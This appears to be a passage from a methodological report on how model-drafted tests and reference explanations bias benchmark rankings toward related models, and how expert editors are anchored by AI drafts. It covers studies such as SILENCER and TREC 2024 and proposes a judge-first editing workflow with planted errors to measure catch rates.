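Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, compared seven models' results on tests they had generated with their results on human-written ones. Because the tests differ in difficulty, the team divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models:

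relative performance = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on the human-written test

Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60% on both tests, a self-bias of 0.103 would equal about 6 percentage points.

To find the cause, the team let each model supply one part of the test at a time. The model either reworded human-written questions, wrote new questions for which another model (OpenAI's o3-mini) replaced human annotators, or supplied the answers to human-written questions.

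| What the tested model supplied | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Most of the bias came from models repeating their own mistakes. Wrong answers account for 67% of it in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, while wording accounts for only 15% and 9%. These percentages are shares of the sum of the parts, which is larger than the total bias because the parts overlap.

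Yuan and colleagues also prove that this advantage can't be negative on average. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question, and let T be the number of models. When each model supplies its own key, the average expected score exceeds the average over all pairings of models by:

(1 / 2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

This is a sum of squares, so it is zero only if all the models answer alike. If every model made the same mistakes with the same probability, an error in the answer key would raise all their scores equally.

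The human-written tests were an imperfect baseline. A statistical check suggested that two of the seven models had seen the mathematics test in training and four had seen the language test. That would inflate those models' scores on the human-written versions, which would hide some of their self-bias and make other models' self-bias look larger.

### Writing the test and grading it

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of writing a test from the effect of grading it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo), and all three translated them into English. The team measured self-bias as how many places higher a model ranked, out of three, on its own test than on the other two models' tests.

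When an independent scoring program graded the translations, Gemini gained 0.12 places from having written the texts, GPT-4.1 gained 0.24 and Claude 0.09. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, the gains rose to 0.26, 0.29 and 0.55. The gain from writing alone was therefore about four-fifths of the combined gain for GPT-4.1, but only about a sixth for Claude. Each model ranked itself first on average across the four languages when it had both roles.

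Each model's texts resembled one another, even across topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts. In Aymara and Bemba, 22% of Gemini's texts broke down into repeated phrases, and Gemini was better than the other models at turning its own broken texts into clean English.

To reduce the advantage a model gets from having written the texts, the team kept the 50 out of 200 that least resembled the rest of that model's output. Compared with keeping a random 50, this cut the advantage by about a fifth for Gemini and GPT-4.1 and removed it for Claude. When the models also did the grading, the filter made almost no difference for GPT-4.1 or Claude.

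Self-bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English. Most benchmark explanations are in English or another widely used language, so this result is relevant here. Xu and colleagues describe the bias as near zero for open-ended questions in English and Korean. That fits Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 gained about 0.2 places in both languages, nearly as much as in Bemba. The study covers only three models and treats the other two models' rankings as the truth, so a single exception is hard to interpret.

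### Valid items that make a worse test

A generated test can also look sound but measure the wrong thing. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two human-written reading tests, CondaQA on negation and DROP on quantities. After they had revised the prompts several times, one of the researchers judged 73% of the new CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid. The final DROP prompt had scored 100% on a pilot of 16 questions, so a drafting prompt needs a larger trial even if it looks perfect on a handful of examples.

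Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared generated and human-written items without knowing which was which. They often preferred the generated ones, probably because these were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely. But the generated tests were generally easier for models. In one published version of the results, five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the originals.

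The CondaQA rankings changed too. Llama-3.3-70B got every variant right in 51% of the human-written question sets, more than any other model. On the generated sets it came last with 36%, behind three OpenAI models and a Qwen model. The generator, GPT-4 Turbo, is also an OpenAI model, so the change is consistent with generator bias. But the percentages imply that each version has only about 44 sets, so a few sets could change the order.

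### What carries over to edited explanations

In the pharmacology benchmark, people wrote the questions and decided the answers. This removes the parts of self-bias that come from the choice and wording of questions, and the finding that model-generated questions are easier doesn't apply. If the benchmark scores only final answers, it also avoids the largest part of self-bias, because the drafting model didn't supply the answer key.

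When a judge model scores the reasoning, wrong steps in the explanation have the same effect as wrong answers in *SILENCER*. Editing should reduce that effect roughly in proportion to the share of errors editors catch. If editors caught 60% of a model's errors at random, the effect of 0.092 in mathematics would fall to about 0.037. The real figure could be higher, because editors don't miss errors at random.

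The small share due to wording may not apply to reference explanations. Yuan and colleagues measured the wording of questions, in tests that gave credit only for matching a recorded answer. They did not measure the style of a reference that a judge compares with a model's reasoning, where layout and choice of steps can affect the grade directly. Gill and colleagues add that experts who approve of a draft are judging whether it is valid, so their approval is poor evidence that it ranks models fairly.

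### One drafting model or several

Assigning questions at random to several drafting models from different developers limits each model's mistakes to a smaller part of the benchmark. Using several models was also the most effective part of the remedy for self-bias in *SILENCER*. In the main experiment, self-bias in mathematics fell from 0.121 to 0.100 when the models reworded one another's questions, pooled their topics and reconsidered their answers in light of the others'. Combining the tests from several models then reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to tests that agreed with the combined result reduced it to 0.014. Across all tasks and methods, the full procedure cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833, with about 30% more computation.

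Increasing the number of generators from three to seven reduced self-bias under simple combination from 0.031 to 0.008. Quadrupling the number of questions left it at about 0.021.

But mistakes were still nearly as common, as the share of answers that o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. The pharmacology benchmark would have a similar problem if four unrelated models had each drafted a quarter of the explanations and the same 30 errors had survived. The related model would match 40% of the wrong references instead of 70%, and its measured score would fall from 79.4% to 77.6%. Its lead over the equally good unrelated model would shrink from 2.4 points to 0.6. The stronger model would still score 77.7%, only 0.1 points ahead of the related model, although their true scores are 81.9% and 76.4%.

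Adding drafting models for variety can introduce more mistakes. The accuracy of the seven generators' answers ranged from 82% to 93%, so an equal mixture contained more mistakes than the best model's work alone. Editors also have to learn the habits of several models instead of one. Using several models is worthwhile mainly when they are about equally accurate.

If the developers record which model drafted each explanation, random assignment also lets them score each model only on questions whose explanations came from unrelated models, or compare its accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on the rest. With 125 questions in one group and 375 in the other, and accuracy near 80%, chance alone gives the difference a standard error of about 4 points. The comparison would therefore detect a large advantage but not one of typical size.

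### Keeping the drafting models out of the ranking

The simplest way to guard against circularity is to leave the drafting model, and any models known to be related to it, out of the ranking. But the model best able to write accurate drafts is often one that readers most want to see ranked. Developers can draft with an older model that nobody needs to compare, but it will probably make more mistakes.

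In the main experiment of *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, none of which had drafted the reference explanations. They needed 1,024 explanations of one to four steps for multiple-choice science questions, and picked GPT-5, GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet at random to write each draft. From more than 15,000 drafts, they discarded those with wrong answers and kept roughly 2,000 that a judge model rated above 8.5 out of 10 for readability and coherence. They then checked these themselves in small batches.

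The drafting models were not among the tested models, but OpenAI made two of the three drafting models and four of the eight tested ones. The filters may also have undone some of the random assignment, since a model whose drafts the judge accepted more often would supply more of the final set.

In an additional experiment, the team tested GPT-5 itself. Its reasoning matched the references about as closely as that of much smaller models, scoring 78.6 out of 100 against 78.4 for Qwen3-4B. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, 84.0, although its developer supplied none of the drafts. These results are evidence against a large generator bias, but the set-up would have hidden some kinds. Every tested model saw an example explanation and had to copy its style and number of steps, and the score measured whether the steps related to one another in the same way, not whether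 they stated the same facts.

Even a strict separation by developer can fail if a tested model learned from the drafting model's output. Suppose one company's model drafts the pharmacology explanations, and another company has trained its own model on thousands of the first model's answers. The second model may have picked up the first one's layout, its tendency to start with the percentage increase, and its mistake about the kidneys. This would give it an advantage on the benchmark even though the companies are unconnected and it had never seen the questions.

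A model's name does not reliably show which other models it is related to. The reference models in *SILENCER* included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so a test of "Llama models" would need to exclude DeepSeek's drafts as well as Llama's. Li and colleagues began their experiments on preference leakage with versions of the small models from before they were trained to follow instructions, because that training might already have included other models' text. They also found that the judge's bias grew with the share of a related model's output in the training data, and that the smallest models showed the most bias, perhaps because they learned surface features such as format more readily than content.

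Benchmark developers rarely know those shares for the models they test. They can exclude the drafting model, its family and any model openly trained on its output, but models trained on that output without disclosure will stay in the ranking.

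## What experts do when they edit a model's draft

The pharmacology benchmark's 60% catch rate is invented, and experiments on how people edit suggest that real rates could be much lower or higher. Editors who read a draft before forming a view are prone to anchoring, in which a suggestion they have already seen pulls their judgement towards it. They may accept a wrong step. They may also keep the model's steps when all are true but an expert starting from a blank page would have chosen others.

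In the experiments most similar to a pharmacist correcting an explanation, doctors edited replies to patients and assessors edited lists of facts. Most of the other experiments used labels, such as the topic of a paragraph. Labels are easier to count than changes to prose, but choosing a label is much simpler than checking an argument.

### Errors that doctors missed

In a simulation published in 2025 in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care physicians review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained an error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors: a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

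For each of the four faulty drafts in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error. Physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four.

If experts caught one third of the wrong explanations, 50 would remain in the pharmacology benchmark instead of 30. If the three models otherwise behaved as before, the related model would score 79.0%, the equally good unrelated model would score 75.0%, and the stronger model would come last with 74.8%.

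Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. The share of drafts that editors change, which the AgroCoT team reported, is therefore a poor measure of how often they catch errors.

These results don't show how many of the errors the physicians would have made without a draft. An experiment with radiologists does separate errors caused by AI suggestions from errors they would have made anyway, although the suggestions were labels rather than explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other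 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time normally but only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Most of these radiologists could have rated the images correctly, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the drop.

Biro and colleagues suspect that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, experts could catch a smaller share of the errors when the drafting model is better. Suppose a new model made 40 errors in the 500 pharmacology explanations, but the pharmacists trusted it more and caught 25% of the errors instead of 60%. Thirty errors would remain, the same number as before.

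Neither experiment closely matches benchmark work. A doctor clearing an inbox wants to send a reply, whereas a benchmark's editor is there to find mistakes and can look things up. Faulty suggestions were also more common in the experiments than errors would be in many drafts. The suggestions were faulty for 22% of the messages and 30% of the later mammograms, compared with errors in 15% of the pharmacology explanations.

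Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The kind of error probably matters. A misheard word often produces a sentence that makes no sense, and the clinician usually knows what the note should contain. The mention of the kidneys in the phenytoin explanation is probably harder to notice as an error, because the sentence makes sense and many drugs do leave the body through the kidneys.

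### How suggestions change labels

An editor's reliance on a model's draft directly affects the model's score when it later takes the test. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 crowdworkers, who were not experts and chose labels instead of editing prose. In the main part of the experiment, the crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination and decided which of 20 labels applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw no suggestions, and others saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

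The team then scored the two models against these human labels, using a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If people attach a label to 20 excerpts and a model attaches it to 30, with 15 in common, precision is 50%, recall is 75% and F1 is 0.60. A model needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

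GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when scored against labels from people who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The models' answers were identical in both comparisons, so the whole gain came from the change in reference labels. For one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

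Having five people review each excerpt didn't stop GPT-4's suggestions from influencing the labels, because all five had seen the same suggestions. In the unaided group, all five people supported only 8% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 38% when the interface highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance. Developers often cite agreement between annotators as evidence of quality, but it is much weaker evidence if the annotators started from the same draft. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The majority labels included 81% to 87% of GPT-4's suggestions across the three ways of presenting them, compared with 40% when people saw no suggestions.

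The advantage may also extend to other models. Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's labels and got an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.44 against labels from unaided people. A reference that moves towards GPT-4's labels would therefore probably help Llama too, even though a different company developed it.

The task was subjective, so the higher scores don't prove that the labels became less accurate. The team also thought specialists might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do. But *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and much smaller experiment, found that four experts in international policy were similarly swayed. The experts assigned topics from an agreed list of 20 to each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India, each working on one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without them.

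Choi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0% when agreement is no better than chance and 100% when two sets of labels are identical. The experts' average agreement with the model was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. Average precision and recall imply an F1 of about 0.50 without suggestions and 0.75 with them, almost as large a rise as the crowdworkers'.

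Agreement was higher with suggestions on all four interviews, but the difference varied widely, from 9 points on one interview to 48 on another. The team reports a very small p-value from a test on 176 paragraphs per condition. This overstates the certainty, because the paragraphs came from four people and four documents, and the two people compared on each document may have differed even without suggestions.

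### What a draft leaves out

An omission is harder to spot than a wrong label or drug name because the editor has to think of something that isn't on the page. *For the record* makes this point about clinical notes. Two of the errors in the physicians' experiment were omissions of urgent signs, one of a clot and one of ketoacidosis.

Choi and colleagues saw how a model's draft affects what experts leave out when their four experts first drew up the list of topics. Two worked from GPT-4's list of 22, and two from the interviews alone. The pair with GPT-4's list mostly grouped or removed its topics instead of adding their own, and agreed on 12, while the unaided pair agreed on 27. All four then settled on a joint list of 20, including five that GPT-4 had missed. One of those five was policing and surveillance, which took up little of the interviews but which the experts insisted on keeping.

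The experts thought aloud as they worked. Those who had suggestions from GPT-4 questioned its broad topics at first, then grew more comfortable with them. The numbers are only suggestive, because each group had two people and each person had different interviews. But this task is more like writing key steps than choosing labels is, because the experts had to decide what was worth including.

Models and experts can differ a lot in what they include. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared the content of clinicians' replies to patients with that of model drafts. About 36% of the clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, compared with 2% of drafts from models that had received no special instructions. Those drafts offered a medical assessment 89% of the time, compared with 34% for the clinicians. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes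 Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested adjusting her diet, and the physician replaced that with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

A pharmacist writing the phenytoin explanation unaided might have included the new blood test after the dose change. An editor who checks each sentence of a draft and finds it true has no particular reason to think of the test. If the edited explanation omits it, a tested model that mentions the test would get no credit, and a model that leaves it out, as the drafting model did, would lose nothing.

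### Edited and unaided lists at TREC

The closest natural test of this effect on a ranking comes from TREC, a long-running series of search technology evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One part of TREC 2024 covered systems that search a collection of documents and write an answer from what they find. NIST's assessors scored the answers against lists of facts. They had written some of these lists unaided and edited others from GPT-4o's drafts.

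The facts work much like key steps. One question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, in which European merchants shipped enslaved people across the Atlantic. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 facts that GPT-4o extracted for this question. Nine are labelled "vital", meaning that a good answer must include them. Two of the vital facts are nearly the same: that the rulers waged wars to capture more slaves, and that they captured slaves from raids and wars. An answer that mentions the wars could get credit twice. Both facts can be true, so an editor looking only for errors might leave them in.

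*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the full comparison. For each of 36 questions, GPT-4o drafted 30 facts from documents that the assessors had already judged relevant. With the documents in front of them, the assessors added, removed and combined facts, which left an average of 14.1 per question. For 20 other questions, they wrote their own lists, which averaged 13.7 facts. The assessor who had made each list then marked which of its facts each system's answer contained, without seeing any output from GPT-4o. A system's main score was the average share of vital facts that its answers fully stated.

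The team ranked 45 submissions by these scores and compared the result with a fully automatic ranking, for which GPT-4o both wrote the lists and matched them with the answers. To measure how similar two rankings are, they used Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of submissions and counts how often the rankings agree about which of the two is better:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

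A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| How assessors made the lists | Questions | τ with the automatic ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Edited GPT-4o's draft | 36 | 0.887 |
| Edited GPT-4o's draft, smaller sample | 20 of the 36 | 0.826 |
| Wrote their own | 20 | 0.727 |

The 45 submissions form 990 pairs. Ignoring ties, the ranking from edited lists disagreed with the automatic one on about 56 pairs, and the ranking from unaided lists disagreed on about 135. Part of that difference comes from the number of questions, because a ranking based on fewer questions is noisier. On 20 questions, the ranking from edited lists disagreed on about 86 pairs, so the smaller sample accounts for a little over a third of the gap in tau.

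Pradeep and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's drafts may have anchored the assessors who edited them, making the edited lists differ from those written from scratch. Some of the published details fit this. The edited facts averaged 7.0 tokens (roughly words), close to the 6.8 in GPT-4o's own lists for the same questions. The facts written without a draft averaged 8.5, compared with 7.2 for GPT-4o. In the example about the triangular trade, assessors left one drafted fact unchanged and cut only the words "captured and" from another.

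But the two groups of questions were different, and no question had both an edited list and an unaided one. With only 20 questions, a different sample might have given a different tau. The edited lists could also have been better, if the drafts reminded assessors of facts they would have overlooked. Anchoring is a plausible explanation for the remaining gap, but the experiment can't establish it.

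The drafts did not noticeably change how the assessors later matched facts with answers. The assessors and GPT-4o agreed that a fact was fully present, or that it was absent, in 71.4% of cases for lists edited from drafts and 76.1% for lists written without them. Any influence from the drafts would therefore have come through the choice and wording of the facts, not from assessors grading more like GPT-4o in general.

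The automatic and human scores agreed closely on the overall ranking but much less on individual questions, where the average tau was only between 0.360 and 0.539. The team also did not test whether submissions built on GPT-4o or related models gained from the edited lists. The result shows that edited references can produce rankings closer to the drafting model's own, but not that they favour that model.

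### When following the draft is right

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) reports a second comparison, using three-level labels for whether a cited document supports a statement. Human judges gave the same label as GPT-4o in 56% of cases when they worked from scratch and in 72% when they edited GPT-4o's labels. The increase alone doesn't show that GPT-4o's labels biased the judges, who may have agreed with them more often because the labels were good.

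That 16-point rise looks like anchoring. But when the team examined the disagreements, an independent human judge agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original human judge, so some judges who edited GPT-4o's labels may have avoided mistakes they would have made alone.

In a German experiment, students who saw a model's suggestions corrected many of them and were more accurate than students who worked unaided. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 21 social science students labelled tweets by their attitude to government measures against the pandemic. The students were not experts, and they were choosing labels rather than editing prose. One group of seven worked unaided, and another saw suggestions from a small language model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labelled. On a set of control tweets, the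 unaided students chose the right label 71% of the time, compared with 91% for the students with suggestions.

The control tweets came from the 200 that the model had trained on, and 97% of its suggestions for them were right. Students who accepted every suggestion would have scored higher than the group did. A version of the model was right on only 68% of tweets kept out of its training, so the students' gain on ordinary tweets was probably smaller.

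The students' corrections are stronger evidence that they did not accept suggestions blindly. They accepted 73% of the suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they did not become more trusting. They rejected more than a quarter, which is not far from the model's error rate on unfamiliar tweets. The mistakes were often obvious. For example, the model mistook a tweet about the protective suit Naomi Campbell wore on a trip for a comment on government measures. Beck and colleagues also cite three earlier studies that found no measurable bias when expert annotators saw suggested labels.

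Those results are consistent with the radiologists' if people correct what looks wrong to them. Current drafting models make fewer obvious mistakes than older, weaker ones, and a larger share of their mistakes will look reasonable to an expert. The German figures are therefore probably too encouraging for a benchmark that uses a strong current model.

Explanations can also raise or lower a reader's opinion of an answer. In *Everything is Plausible*, Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings from crowdworkers on 100 questions about everyday situations. The crowdworkers did no editing, but they were competent in the subject, since it was common sense. For the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question, GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against. The crowdworkers rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

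On the two sets of questions, arguments for wrong answers raised their ratings by 0.47 and 0.45 points, and arguments against correct answers lowered their ratings by 1.39 and 1.08 points. Unexpectedly, arguments for correct answers also lowered their ratings, by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues think that calling an answer plausible may undersell it when readers already find it very likely. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the shifts could reflect a different group of raters.

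Correct answers scored higher on average than wrong ones when both came with the same kind of argument. On one of the sets, however, wrong answers scored higher after an argument in their favour (2.81) than correct answers did after an argument against them (2.72). Showing editors an argument against every keyed answer would therefore also cast doubt on many correct keys, and somebody would have to settle each case.

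### How much time drafts save

The assessors at TREC took about an hour per question to edit a list and about two and a half hours to write one. The questions differed between the two tasks, but the gap is large. Pradeep and colleagues take the hour of editing as a sign that the assessors were not just approving GPT-4o's facts. If each of the 500 pharmacology explanations took as long, editing them would take 500 hours and writing them 1,250, leaving 750 hours that could be spent on rechecking.

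Short labelling tasks leave less time to save. The crowdworkers in the New York experiment took 54 seconds per excerpt on average without suggestions, and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. The groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful these were, which may explain the extra time. Those given suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested their understanding.

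The policy experts, by contrast, worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. These averages leave out one expert, who was delayed by interruptions. Of the other three, one sped up only from 110 words a minute to 130, while another went from 87 to 330. The experts also agreed more with the model when they had suggestions, so they may have saved time partly by spending less of it thinking of different answers.

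For patient messages, the time savings are small or uncertain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In trials in real clinics, doctors made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Measured savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that research at New York University found a saving of about 20 seconds, or 7%, per reply.

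Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth estimated how much editing a model's draft would need without timing anyone. They took replies that clinicians had written without a draft and used a small judge model to find which parts of a model's draft matched them. An editor would have to delete anything in the draft without a match and add anything missing. The team combined both kinds of edit into an F1 score, which they interpret as the share of editing that the draft would save. The best models scored 0.25 and 0.26, so by that reading their drafts would save about a quarter of the editing.

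When the team used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the saving was 24%, almost the same as with the model's draft. Most of the estimated editing therefore comes from competent clinicians writing different replies to the same message, rather than from errors in the model's text. Benchmark editors will differ in a similar way, so a heavily edited explanation may reflect more of one pharmacist's preferences without containing fewer mistakes. The estimate also assumes that clinicians turn every draft into the reply they would have written. Real editors accept much that they would have written differently, as the unedited messages in the physicians' experiment show.

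According to Dartmouth's account of the study, editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply, but the researchers have left measuring actual editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. For longer drafts, he guesses that physicians would benefit substantially only if they changed less than 30% of the text. If the same holds for benchmark explanations, experts would do better to discard a draft that needs a complete rewrite.

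Very short editing times are a warning sign that an expert isn't checking the drafts. Beck and colleagues discarded the labels of one student in the German experiment who spent less than a second per tweet on average and accepted almost every suggestion. All the other students took at least seven seconds. An explanation takes longer to read than a tweet, so a pharmacist who approves one in ten seconds has probably not checked it.

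## Organising the editing so that errors are found

Once an editor has read a draft, it is hard to tell which of their views came from it. Editors should therefore answer the question themselves, and note their reasons, before they open the draft. In the pharmacology benchmark, the work on each explanation would go in this order:

1. The pharmacist sees only the question and its options, chooses an answer, and writes down the few facts that decide it. The editing software locks these notes.
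2. The pharmacist opens the draft and the answer key and marks every point where they differ from the notes.
3. The pharmacist checks each claim in the draft against a source and records the passage that supports it.
4. The pharmacist looks for missing steps and for other valid routes to the answer.
5. A second pharmacist settles any point still in dispute.

Suppose the phenytoin draft wrongly names the kidneys. A pharmacist who reads the draft first has to notice one wrong word in a sentence that otherwise makes sense. If the pharmacist has already written "liver enzymes near their limit, level rises steeply, repeat blood test", they only have to see that the notes and the draft name different organs. Comparing the two also shows that the draft leaves out the blood test.

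Notes don't help with claims the pharmacist never thought about. If the draft adds a target range for phenytoin in the blood, the pharmacist needs a source to check the figures. The pharmacist should look up every claim, even the ones that look fine.

Looking for other routes protects tested models that reason well but differently. A pharmacologist could answer the phenytoin question with a formula:

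steady level = K × daily dose / (V − daily dose)

Here V is the most the liver can remove daily, and K is the level at which it removes half that amount. If V is 500 mg a day and K is 4 mg per litre, a daily dose of 300 mg gives a level of 6 mg per litre, and 400 mg gives 16 mg per litre. An answer that reaches D this way is correct, but it may not state in words that removal cannot keep pace with the dose. If the reference contains only the draft's reasoning, a judge model could mark that answer down.

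The comparison can also correct the expert. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), an annotator labelled public comments on a proposal, then saw labels from four language models and could revise. The annotator's first label for one comment was that the proposal improved the health of less affluent people. A passage quoted by one model showed that this was too narrow, so the annotator changed the label to cover the whole population. No model framed the comment as the annotator did, before or after the revision, so an annotator who started from the models' labels might have missed that framing.

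### Judging first in practice

Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, describe a similar order of work at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators labelled what short texts in eleven languages imply about their speakers, for example that the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. Citing the experiments by Choi and colleagues and by Schroeder and colleagues, the team showed model output only after the annotators had made their own judgements.

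One trained annotator per language labelled the texts and flagged borderline cases for discussion. A senior expert then audited a random selection and reviewed some of the cases where a model disagreed with the annotator. The expert made the final decision but kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it, so close calls did not default to the model's label.

Model output was still useful at that late stage, because people overlook things too. The company's older labels, from routine work, were mostly right where annotators had applied them, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels. But recall was often around 0.5, so annotators had missed about half the texts that deserved a label. One was the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which a model caught. (The comparison used a sample rich in disagreements between models and annotators, so it probably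 overstates how much they missed in general.)

The order of work didn't remove all circularity. The team chose texts to relabel partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with their old labels, and later ranked the same model on those texts. It came first on five of the nine labels, and Gao and colleagues advise taking the selection method into account when reading its scores. The annotators also followed guidelines that GPT-4o had helped to develop. A benchmark's developers can avoid that influence by writing the editors' instructions themselves.

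*WhoSaidIt* concerns labels rather than prose, and it did not test the opposite order, so its results can't show how much the precaution helped. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) offers some encouraging evidence. Specialists who mark arousals in sleep recordings produced more consistent results when they used AI as a quality-control step, although some relied on it too heavily and accepted false positives.

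*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 50 students. Each will lock in their own review, then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same length of time. The trial should show whether late feedback helps more than extra time, but not whether it is better than early feedback.

### What the order costs in time

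Gao and colleagues report that a labelling job that once took two weeks now takes three hours because a model does it, but they don't report how long their annotators took.

A rough budget for the pharmacology benchmark can start from the hour per question that TREC assessors spent editing. The other times in this table are assumptions.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Answering and noting reasons first (500 questions, 15 minutes each) | 125 |
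| Editing the drafts, including the source checks (500, one hour each) | 500 |
| Settling disputes (100 explanations, 30 minutes each) | 50 |
| Planting errors and removing them afterwards (40, 15 minutes each) | 10 |
| Total | 685 |

Judging first makes the editing take a quarter longer, but the total is still well below the 1,250 hours needed to write every explanation from scratch. If a second pharmacist repeated the first two tasks for every question, the total would be 1,310 hours, and the drafts would no longer save time.

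The extra time is harder to justify for short texts. *For the record* reviews simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a drafted clinical note. Adding fifteen minutes of preparation would more than quadruple the total time. The locked notes are also too brief to serve as the unaided control set, for which experts have to write full explanations.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

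Developers can plant errors in the drafts and count how many the editors correct, since they can't count the real errors that editors miss. Before editing begins, a pharmacist who will not be an editor checks 40 of the 500 drafts, puts one error into each, and records the original wording. The editors then work through all 500 without knowing which ones contain planted errors. Afterwards the developers restore the original wording wherever a planted error survived. This step is easy to forget, and skipping it would leave the benchmark worse than before.

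Suppose the editors correct 24 of the 40:

catch rate = planted errors corrected / errors planted = 24 / 40 = 60%

errors left = natural errors corrected × (1 − catch rate) / catch rate

The editors also corrected 45 natural errors, so about 45 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 30 remain. With only 40 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is wide, at about 45% to 74%, so the number of remaining errors could be from 16 to 56, or 3% to 11% of the benchmark. In the earlier example, the stronger model came out ahead of the related one only if fewer than about 16 references were wrong, so the developers could not use this test to determine whether their ranking was right. Planting 100 errors and catching 60 would narrow the range of remaining errors to between 20 and 45.

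An edit should count as finding a planted error only if it corrects that error, because some physicians who edited faulty replies to patients changed the text but left the error in.

The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones, which they may not be. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters examined 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into research papers. They judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. An editor who knows no pharmacology can still notice text that doesn't fit, and the measured catch rate will then be too high.

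*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes a similar problem with errors planted in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the models caught nearly all of them. Litvak made the errors harder by deleting text as well as changing it, for example by removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

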